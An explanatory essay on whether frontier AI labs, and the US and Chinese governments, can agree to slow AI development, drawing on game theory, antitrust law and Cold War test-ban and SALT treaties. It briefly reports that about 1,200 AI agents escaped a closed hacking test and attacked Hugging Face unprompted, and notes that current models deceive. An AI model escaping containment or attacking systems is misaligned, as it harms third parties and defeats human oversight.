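# Coordination among Western AI labs and between the United States and China

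## Kinds of agreement between AI labs, and who must consent to them

A few companies train the world's most capable AI models. These frontier labs compete for customers, researchers and processing power, and each has reason to fear falling behind. Coordination means that two or more labs each adjust what they do on the understanding that the others will too. It can range from a minor step, such as sharing a warning about a cyberattack, to a major commitment, such as promising to stop training. Whether two Western labs can coordinate more easily than a Western lab and a Chinese one depends a good deal on what they are trying to agree on and who else must consent.

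The main Western labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now often called "SpaceXAI" in news reports) in the United States, and Mistral in France. The main Chinese labs include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) and ByteDance. Several of the Chinese labs publish "open-weight" models, which anybody can download and run. A lab cannot recall such a model after release, so it has to make any promise about the model beforehand.

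People have proposed slowing AI down since at least 2023, but the question became pressing in 2026, when AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building AI. In June Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In July about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a closed test of their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking for a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed it the same day, according to Huamani (2026) in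 *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

### Five kinds of agreement, from cheap to costly

Sharing information on threats is the least demanding kind of agreement between developers. A lab that finds a new way of hijacking its models, or an agent loose on someone else's servers, tells the other labs. It risks some embarrassment but doesn't have to slow down. Even rival governments can consider this kind of agreement. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, and Amodei (2026) welcomed the move in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

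Labs give up more when they test each other's models, because the tester learns something about how the other company works. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models and published the results. The models were already public, which limited the exposure. Deeper access is harder to get, even for evaluators who are not competitors, and a direct rival would presumably get less. The blogger thezvi observed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs that had promised outside evaluators employee-level access were not granting it in full, because they had intellectual property to protect.

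Common safety standards affect how a lab spends its money as well as what it discloses. A standard might set which tests a model must pass before release, or how a company protects its systems from theft. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body to write such rules, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says it is modeled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. The founders hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Common standards do not stop the labs from racing, because they place the same burden on every lab and the fastest still wins.

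Limits on pace are different because they restrain the race. Pacing means deliberately improving models more slowly, without stopping, and a lab that keeps to a limit gives up models it could have built and sold. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the most concrete proposal so far. He wants developers to commit to "common limits" that none will cross until researchers reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next fragment of text (lower is better). Pachocki expects transformative new abilities once models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but he did not say where the first limit should be.

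OpenAI and Anthropic would also have to agree on how to measure their models before they could agree on a limit, and each would know which measure favoured it. Anthropic's models split text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their score per fragment, as Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. A naive comparison would therefore put Anthropic much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI.

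A full pause, in which labs stop a defined kind of training or release until stated conditions are met, requires the greatest sacrifice. Individual companies have paused temporarily on their own, as OpenAI did with some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, but a collective pause has only been proposed. *Coordinated Pausing*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four versions, from loosest to strictest. In the first, a developer whose model shows dangerous capabilities pauses voluntarily, under public pressure. In the second, developers agree beforehand to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who all agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. The third version illustrates the sacrifice involved, since a careful lab might have to stop work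 because a competitor's model had failed. Amodei has talked of slowing down but still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

This ordering is rough, since a demanding safety standard could easily burden a lab more than a generous speed limit. But the steps get harder as they move from what a lab discloses to what it may build.

### Three levels, and the consents at each

Such a deal can be between labs, between labs and their own government, or between governments. The planned Standards Authority is a deal between labs. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is between labs and their own government. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* noted. In December the companies agreed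 to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and said they would aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The hotline between Washington and Beijing involves only the two governments.

Some agreements include both governments and companies. Six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) in November. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. The American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international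 declaration on AI safety and security* pointed out.

Two American labs that want a deal need approval from their boards, and directors owe duties to shareholders, who may not want a rival to catch up. The deal must also comply with antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the chief American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a pact to restrict output, and that existing statutory exemptions give only partial protection. Felstead (2026) raised the same doubt about a pause in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. No official has to approve a deal in advance, and OpenAI maintains that it, Anthropic and Google need no government waiver to work together on safety, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. But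 a deal can still be challenged in court afterwards. Huamani reported that within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google over the alleged slowdown agreement.

An agreement between an American lab and a Chinese lab requires all of that and the consent of both governments. Testing each other's unreleased models, or comparing notes on how to secure them, can mean giving technology to a foreign company, which is subject to export controls. The American government has already applied such controls to models themselves. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Without Beijing's approval, a Chinese lab is very unlikely to promise an American competitor that it will slow down, even if Chinese law doesn't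 require that approval.

Neither government welcomed the plan the American lab heads put forward in September. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and the state newspaper China Daily objected to a safety framework that left China out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

| Whose consent? | Two American labs | An American and a Chinese lab |
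|---|---|---|
| Both companies' boards | Yes | Yes |
| American antitrust authorities and courts | They must tolerate the deal, which is doubtful for pacing or a pause | The same, at least for the American lab |
| American export-control officials | Seldom | Probably, wherever unreleased models or technical know-how change hands |
| The White House | Useful, perhaps not essential | Yes, in practice |
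| The Chinese government | No | Yes, in practice |

Two American labs also have the advantage that one legislature could bind them both. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that in November Amodei proposed a law under which a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. If Congress passed it, OpenAI and Anthropic would both have to comply, whether or not they trusted each other. Congress cannot do the same to DeepSeek's work in China, so the nearest substitute is an agreement between the two governments, each of which would have to hold its own labs to it.

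### Why labs need an agreement at all

A lab could slow down by itself, and Anthropic has done so a little. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to impose a much longer wait, 60 to 90 days, on everyone. He may have other reasons for starting low, but in a collective action problem one would expect a company to do less alone than it would accept if its rivals had to do it too. In such a problem, all the parties would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest not to.

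*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, gave an early account of how competition between AI companies can reduce safety. If several companies are building a similar system and the first to finish gains the most, one of them may trim its safety testing to go faster. This raises its chance of coming first and lowers everyone else's, so the others trim too. They finish in much the same order as they would have otherwise, but with more dangerous products. Other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, mostly avoid this, and Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because liability law, regulation and customers make unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them. They expected these pressures to work less well on AI, because buyers and regulators cannot easily tell how safe a model is and much of the harm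 may fall on third parties.

The argument assumes that being first gives a company a real advantage. Askell and colleagues admit that it may not, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They don't object to competition in general, only to companies competing by cutting safety. This distinction matters in antitrust law. A price war is also a collective action problem for the companies in it, but antitrust law exists partly to stop them from solving it, because customers gain from the low prices. A race to cut safety is a similar problem for the companies, but it can leave the public worse off. Pacing raises a difficulty because it delays better products as well as dangerous ones.

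On their account, five things make cooperation more likely. Each company must be fairly confident that the others will cooperate. It also helps if mutual restraint brings large gains, if a company that holds back alone loses little, if one that cheats gains little, and if everyone loses badly when nobody holds back. Cooperation is harder for labs that are nearly level, because a small increase in speed can then change who leads.

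Game theorists distinguish two situations that people often confuse. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would rather hold back together than race each other. In an assurance game, which Askell and colleagues call a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. A lab that knew for certain its rival was about to slow down would press on and take the market in a prisoner's dilemma, but would slow down too in an assurance game, where it races only for fear of being left behind.

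Slowing down alone is a mistake in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, so the risk of doing so does not show which game the labs are playing. Axios called their position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat, but that is also true in an assurance game. So is the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development described in a statement that more than 1,200 lab employees signed in July. Lab heads who say they would slow down if others did are describing an assurance game. They may mean it, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say this.

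The remedy depends on whether labs face an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, good evidence that the other side is keeping its word can be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma it is not, because a lab does better by racing even when it is sure its rival will hold back. Something must make cheating less attractive, such as fines, liability or the prospect of later retaliation. Repeated dealings can supply that prospect and make a prisoner's dilemma more like an assurance game. Askell and colleagues add in a note that very rapid AI progress would work against this, since the race would then resemble a single round with no later chance to reward or punish. This worry was speculative in 2019 but is less so now that labs report AI doing much of their engineering.

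Industry bodies can sometimes provide the penalties. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a scheme of the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and has the better reputation. They suggest the Institute may do better because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. If they are right, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI is at a disadvantage, because its founders intend to run it without government oversight.

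Four conditions affect whether two labs can reach an agreement and keep it. They need the legal freedom to agree, which antitrust law may deny to two American companies and export controls may deny to an American and a Chinese one. They need trust, or enough confidence in the other side to risk moving first. Each needs control over its own conduct, because a company's promise to slow down means little if its government can order it to speed up. And they need verification, a way for one lab to check that the other is keeping its word without learning enough to catch up with it.

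## The case that Western labs can agree first

The best-known plan for starting with Western labs comes from Dario Amodei, whose own company would have to slow down under it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In January he had been far more pessimistic, calling a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democracies slowed down, and he couldn't see how anyone would persuade them to stop.

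Amodei gave two reasons for calling for a slowdown in September. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. They did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to hijack computers across the whole internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

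He also thinks labs could now use a delay well. When people called for a pause in 2023, models were too weak to deceive anyone or attack a network, and he compares studying their safety then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can study the behavior directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

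None of this resolves his January worry about authoritarian countries, which he deals with by splitting the problem into steps and leaving those countries until last.

### Amodei's three steps

First, each lab would admit embedded evaluators, outside examiners with roughly the access an employee has. They would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished products. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. Amodei considers it the key to verifying any later promise about pace, presumably because rivals can't see how a lab is training its models. Embedding evaluators also avoids most of the antitrust problem because, as Holland & Knight point out, it doesn't require competitors to coordinate.

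Rivals have to agree with each other only at the second step, which Amodei calls "Democratic Coordination". Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. For example, they might decide that once a model can break into software at a certain success rate, its developer must certify that it meets certain alignment standards before developing it further. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei also suggested limiting training compute, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. He concedes that some of this would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Some lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies dislike the idea of a waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

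The third step is for the United States and other democracies to negotiate with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei has raised four possible agreements, which range from narrow to sweeping:

1. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He hoped Trump and Xi Jinping would agree on one when they met in September, according to remarks quoted in A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), a blog post hostile to him.
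2. A global standards body. He admits it would be hard to give such a body "real teeth", as TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reported.
3. A speed limit on AI progress. In the remarks about biological weapons he called this a longer-term goal and "very difficult", because both countries have military reasons to press ahead.
4. A global pause in developing frontier models. He brings it up briefly and calls agreement on it "unlikely".

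The agreements get harder to reach as each government has to give up more. The United States and China have both renounced biological weapons by treaty, so they would give up little by agreeing not to make them with AI. A speed limit would hold back a technology that both countries want for their armed forces. But an agreement that requires little sacrifice may still be hard to check. The blog's author objected that nobody could detect a breach of the weapons ban until somebody used the weapon, whereas other countries could detect a nuclear test even in the 1950s.

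Amodei puts agreement among democracies before agreement with autocracies, partly because he doubts that anyone could verify an autocracy's compliance. He also thinks democracies can slow down safely only while they are ahead, so he wants to keep their lead "as large as possible" by withholding chips from China and penalising the distillation of American models. His answer to the objection he raised in January is that democracies can slow down somewhat without China's consent if China is far enough behind.

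He wrote that the steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order" and that some may be much harder than others. In November he backed Washington's early talks with Beijing, though the second step was far from complete. So his view is better read as a claim about where agreement is easiest than as advice to ignore China until the West has finished.

Some critics reject even this looser version. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a reply to an earlier essay of Amodei's, argues that if AI is as dangerous as he believes, governance can't be limited to one coalition. The institute wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next major leap in capability. It would also give a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any single coalition the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. This is a strong objection to a coalition of democracies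 that sets the rules and invites others later, but a weaker one to two American labs agreeing to slow down, because they can do that without claiming authority over anyone else.

### What Western labs have in common

The most obvious advantage is a shared legal system. Two American labs can write their promises into a contract and, if the contract is lawful, ask an American court to enforce it. Congress can also regulate every American lab. In a passage from his September essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei calls regulation the "most effective method of pacing" because it covers labs that would not cooperate voluntarily.

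The advantage applies only to American labs, since Congress has no such power over Mistral's work in France. That may not matter much for pacing. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate progress at the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, an agreement between the two would cover much of the work that needs slowing.

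Western labs also compete for the same staff, and in his second essay Amodei describes how Anthropic uses this. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, so it deserves some caution, but the mechanism is plausible and requires no agreement between the labs. It works only between companies that want to hire the same people, and it is better suited to spreading safety practices than to slowing anyone down, since a lab can adopt a popular practice and still develop AI as fast as before.

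Employees of rival labs have also acted together. After they signed their July statement on the pressure to race, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at two companies in three years, spoke out individually, resigning from Anthropic and warning in repeated interviews that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A lab that secretly broke a promise to slow down would have to worry that someone like him would tell a reporter. But Coxon spoke about the general danger, which is easier than exposing a specific breach and probably carries less legal risk.

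A shared evaluator would also help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Amodei named METR as the kind of group he wanted inside Anthropic. An evaluator working in both companies could tell each whether the other was keeping its commitments, without revealing how the other builds its models.

Finally, only a few people have to agree. Katja Grace (2026) made this argument in *An easy coordination problem?* in April, five months before Amodei's first essay. She noted that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity, yet all seem to accept that the race cannot be stopped. She asked whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if the four talked and decided they wanted one. She suspected that they are rich, clever and well connected enough to win over the other people they need and work out how to police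 a pause, but she didn't think they were trying as hard as they could.

Grace's post is short and consists mostly of questions, so it challenges the common assumption more than it proves anything. It also favours starting with Western labs less than it first appears to, because she counts China's leader among the people who must agree and is just as impatient with the idea that he can't be reached. She asks whether none of the chief executives has his phone number or anything he wants. If having few decision-makers makes agreement easy, it should make an agreement with China easier too.

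The four men's behaviour in September partly tested her argument. She was right that they could agree publicly on the need for restraint, which they did in less than a day. But she also assumed they could win over the other people whose cooperation they needed, and they were much less successful at that. Trump rejected the slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports, and customers sued the four men's companies.

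### What the lab heads promised

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed Amodei within hours, but their statements committed them to very different things. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He also promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Musk wrote that Amodei was right and reposted his own warning from 2023. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concluded that neither statement fully endorsed the plan. Hassabis expressed support, but Alberto mentions a commitment only from Altman. Miller (2026) wrote in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the three had endorsed "variations" of Amodei's proposal.

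So the two leading labs had promised to take the first step, which each could take without the other's permission. Nobody had accepted a limit on pace, including Amodei, whose firm commitment that day was to admit evaluators. The endorsements are decent evidence that Western labs can agree on outside scrutiny, but much weaker evidence that they can agree to slow down.

Amodei and Altman disagreed on how to begin the second step. Amodei wrote that labs would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on pace, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the subscribers who sued the companies now cite both remarks and built their complaint from the companies' public statements. In an open society, public promises help rivals believe one another, but plaintiffs can also quote them in court.

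Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was not among the three who backed the plan. His absence matters more for a limit on pace than for shared testing, because a company that stays outside a voluntary slowdown can use the time to catch up. Meta later signed the White House accord on internal controls and auditors, so it accepts some common commitments, but that accord doesn't require anyone to slow down.

### Monitoring without penalties

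Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the plan's first step. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors have influence only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose ruinous fines. Anthropic invited its evaluators and could presumably ask them to leave.

Karpf thinks money would weaken the evaluators even if they stayed. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees doing similar work beside them will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If the AI industry's own funders match the salaries, the evaluators will depend on people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and failed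 to stop its fraud.

Later developments strengthen the comparison. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it $1 billion over five years. The magazine also notes that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine is hostile to Amodei, and neither fact shows that an evaluator has been lenient. Still, they illustrate Karpf's remark that AI safety is "a very small world". Personal ties help Western labs trust one another, but they also make it harder to find an evaluator whom outsiders will trust.

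This objection stems from a broader complaint about motive. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but says that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf (2026) added in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned. On this view, Anthropic will keep its promises only until doing so becomes expensive.

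The strength of Karpf's objection depends on whether the labs are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, the objection holds only if the evaluators are dishonest or see too little. In a prisoner's dilemma, which Karpf clearly believes the labs are in, monitoring only records the cheating. Anthropic's push to go public is consistent with his view, but it is also what a company might do if it expected its rivals to keep racing.

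Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants us to trust the industry to regulate itself. The September essay already asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. In the second essay, of 30 November, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", a line that thezvi quotes with approval. He then set out five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives them in detail:

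1. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or third parties that the government approves, would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release and even its training or use inside the company.
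3. Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. The wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to improve the next one would apply after a large jump in capability, and the regulator could extend it.
5. Models that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security. If they fell short, the authorities could stop their training or deployment.

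The second and fifth principles supply much of what Karpf found missing. Under them, an official could halt a training run because of the evaluators' findings, which would hurt a company far more than a critical report. Amodei also wants to leave existing liability law in place, so a company that followed every rule would still pay for harm it caused through carelessness. States could also pass stricter laws in most areas.

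Karpf also complained that Amodei favours only rules that give Anthropic an advantage. The waiting period somewhat weakens that complaint, because it is several times longer than the 14 days Anthropic is trying on its own. The American Conservative similarly argues that heavy regulation would strangle young companies and protect incumbents. Amodei would apply his rules only at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, but a small company about to catch up would have to follow them.

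Thezvi likes the principles but doubts that the first two would have much force in practice. He thinks a company could game a risk report if it wanted to, and he accuses Anthropic of already writing one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it follows. Most major labs already test their models before release, so a legal duty to test changes little unless somebody can act on a bad result. The power to block a model is therefore the most important part of the proposal, and the companies can't create it by themselves.

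Only legislation can create it, and Congress has passed very little so far. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and could pass a bill, but the White House may not welcome it, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Delay is harmful if AI is improving as fast as Amodei says. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had already compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

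Amodei described the second step differently in the two essays. In September, frontier companies in democratic countries were to coordinate, with government support where the law was an obstacle. In November, "democratic governments and industry" were to govern the pace together. He had favoured regulation all along, so this is a change of emphasis, but it makes his plan depend more on the US government and less on whether Altman and Musk keep their word. American labs share a single government, but that won't help them much in limiting the pace until it is willing to act.

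## The case that rival governments can agree where companies cannot

Amodei leaves China until last because he expects agreement with an authoritarian government to be hardest. The Cold War gives some reason to doubt this. The United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with nuclear weapons for decades, yet they agreed to limit their tests and missiles and set up crisis hotlines. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, use this record to argue that the United States can make a deal with China on AI and still compete with it. One can go further and argue that hostile governments may find it easier to agree than companies that compete for customers.

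The argument rests on powers that governments have and companies lack. A government can sign a treaty without worrying about antitrust law, and it can bind everyone on its territory, whereas Altman can make promises only for OpenAI. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, each government undertook "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" the banned explosions at any place under its control.

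Governments can also punish a rival that cheats. If one lab breaks a promise to slow down, the others can criticise it or start racing again, but they can't fine it, and their investors may not let them hold back while the cheater pulls ahead. A government can impose sanctions or cut off exports. The ability to punish matters most in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side is otherwise better off cheating.

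The last premise is that both governments fear losing control of AI. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, recall that in 1985 Reagan asked Gorbachev whether their countries could put aside their differences if aliens invaded, and Gorbachev said they could. They think powerful AI puts Washington and Beijing in a similar position. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, also holds that neither country can fully address the risks alone. But this premise looks weak now, because Trump has called the danger a hoax, and a deal is unlikely if only one side is afraid.

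Even if all the premises hold, hostile governments still lack trust and need some way to check on each other, as the superpowers did during the Cold War.

### Two treaties and what they left out

In May 1955 the Soviet Union proposed an end to nuclear tests. The talks took eight years, mostly because the two sides couldn't agree on how to catch cheating. In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, told President Eisenhower that a promise would be enough because other countries would detect any nuclear explosion. Eisenhower replied that they could be sure of detecting only the largest explosions.

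In 1958 experts from both blocs designed a monitoring network of 170 to 180 posts on land and 10 on ships, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. Inspectors would visit a site when the instruments could not distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. American underground tests then showed that this was harder than the experts had believed, which made inspections more important. The United States lowered its minimum to seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union would not accept more than three. In July 1963 Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev ruled out even one because he thought the inspectors would spy, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003).

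The negotiators solved the problem by leaving underground tests, which needed inspectors, out of the ban. The treaty banned explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where both sides agreed that their existing systems could detect cheating. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. Kennedy and the British prime minister had offered a ban on atmospheric tests in 1961, but the Soviet Union had refused. Once Khrushchev changed his mind, the three governments finished the treaty in ten days, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis.

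The Limited Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, which was its main purpose, but did little to slow the arms race. Kennedy had won his generals' support by promising an aggressive program of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories, and underground testing continued for three more decades. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty eased the pressure on governments to go further by ending the tests that the public could see. France and China did not join and tested above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively. A similar AI treaty might restrict which models a lab releases, since outsiders can see a release, but leave the lab free to train and use stronger models in private.

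SALT I, the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, went further by limiting the weapons themselves. The talks lasted from November 1969 to May 1972 and produced a treaty restricting missile defenses and a five-year freeze on the number of long-range missile launchers. Neither side had to admit inspectors. Each used its own satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with the other side's satellites or deliberately hide anything from them, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

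The freeze did not cover long-range bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States led in both. It was fitting single missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on the missiles inside. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from the month of the signing, acknowledges that the United States had no plans to build more land-based missiles and that its only ongoing program was for multiple warheads. The Soviet Union had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year. The Americans therefore stopped a Soviet build-up without giving up much that they wanted.

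The two sides returned to what they had left out in November 1974, when they agreed on a framework for a second treaty. It would limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers in total and to 1,320 systems with multiple warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But satellites didn't prevent disputes even about the freeze. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists new Soviet silos among the alleged violations. The silos were apparently for launch control, but a photograph of a silo doesn't prove what it is for.

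In a column for The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha objects to Amodei's use of SALT as a model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Satellites could count missiles, he writes, but a data center training the next model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. This is a good objection to a limit on the rate of progress, but it is weaker against a limit on the number or size of data centers, which would be closer to what SALT froze.

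### Scientists in each other's laboratories

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's weapons scientists visit their nuclear test sites for the Joint Verification Experiment, which tried out ways of measuring the size of an underground explosion. The results allowed both countries to ratify a treaty in 1990 that limited tests to 150 kilotons, according to *Doomed to Cooperate* (Phippen, 2020), an interview with Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory at the time. The scientists' task was to find a way to check a limit that neither country could have checked well from outside.

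After the Soviet Union collapsed, people worried that someone would steal or sell its nuclear material. Hecker visited the Russian laboratories in 1992 and came back with a list of joint projects. Officials in Washington told him there was no way they would do all of them, and the Russian government feared that the Americans would learn too much. He did not get permission to work more closely with the Russians until 1994. The two sides then improved the security of Russian nuclear materials without sharing secret weapons information, and the work put no limit on either country's arsenal.

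Hecker (2023) reports in *Epilogue* that nobody stole a Russian weapon and that very little material or expertise leaked. He led the work and has an interest in its success, but he gives much of the credit to the Russian scientists, who stayed in Russia through terrible economic conditions. Some of them might have stayed without American help.

Contacts between American and Russian weapons scientists ended for political reasons. After the crisis in Ukraine began in February 2014, both governments refused to let the scientists meet or even attend each other's conferences. Washington was still willing to cooperate on security, and Moscow on science and civilian nuclear energy, but each treated the cooperation the other wanted as a favor.

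This history does not fit well with the view that governments agree more easily than the people who work for them. The scientists wanted to do more, and the governments first delayed the work and then stopped it. It is weaker evidence about companies, because these laboratories belonged to the state and had no customers to lose. The timing is more informative. The superpowers were able to make both treaties while openly hostile because neither treaty required anyone to enter the other side's territory. Visits began only when relations improved under Gorbachev, and they stopped when relations broke down. If the same holds for AI, the United States and China could agree now on things they can check from outside, but sending American evaluators into Chinese labs would have to wait for better relations.

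### Which safety research rivals could share

Rivals also share technology when it suits them both. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for AI safety research with the same features.

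They judged each area of research by four risks of working on it together. Joint work might make the most advanced AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

| Area | Example | A risk of working on it together |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Proving how much compute a training run used | A hidden flaw lets one side fake compliance |
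| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | One side shapes the standard to suit its own companies |
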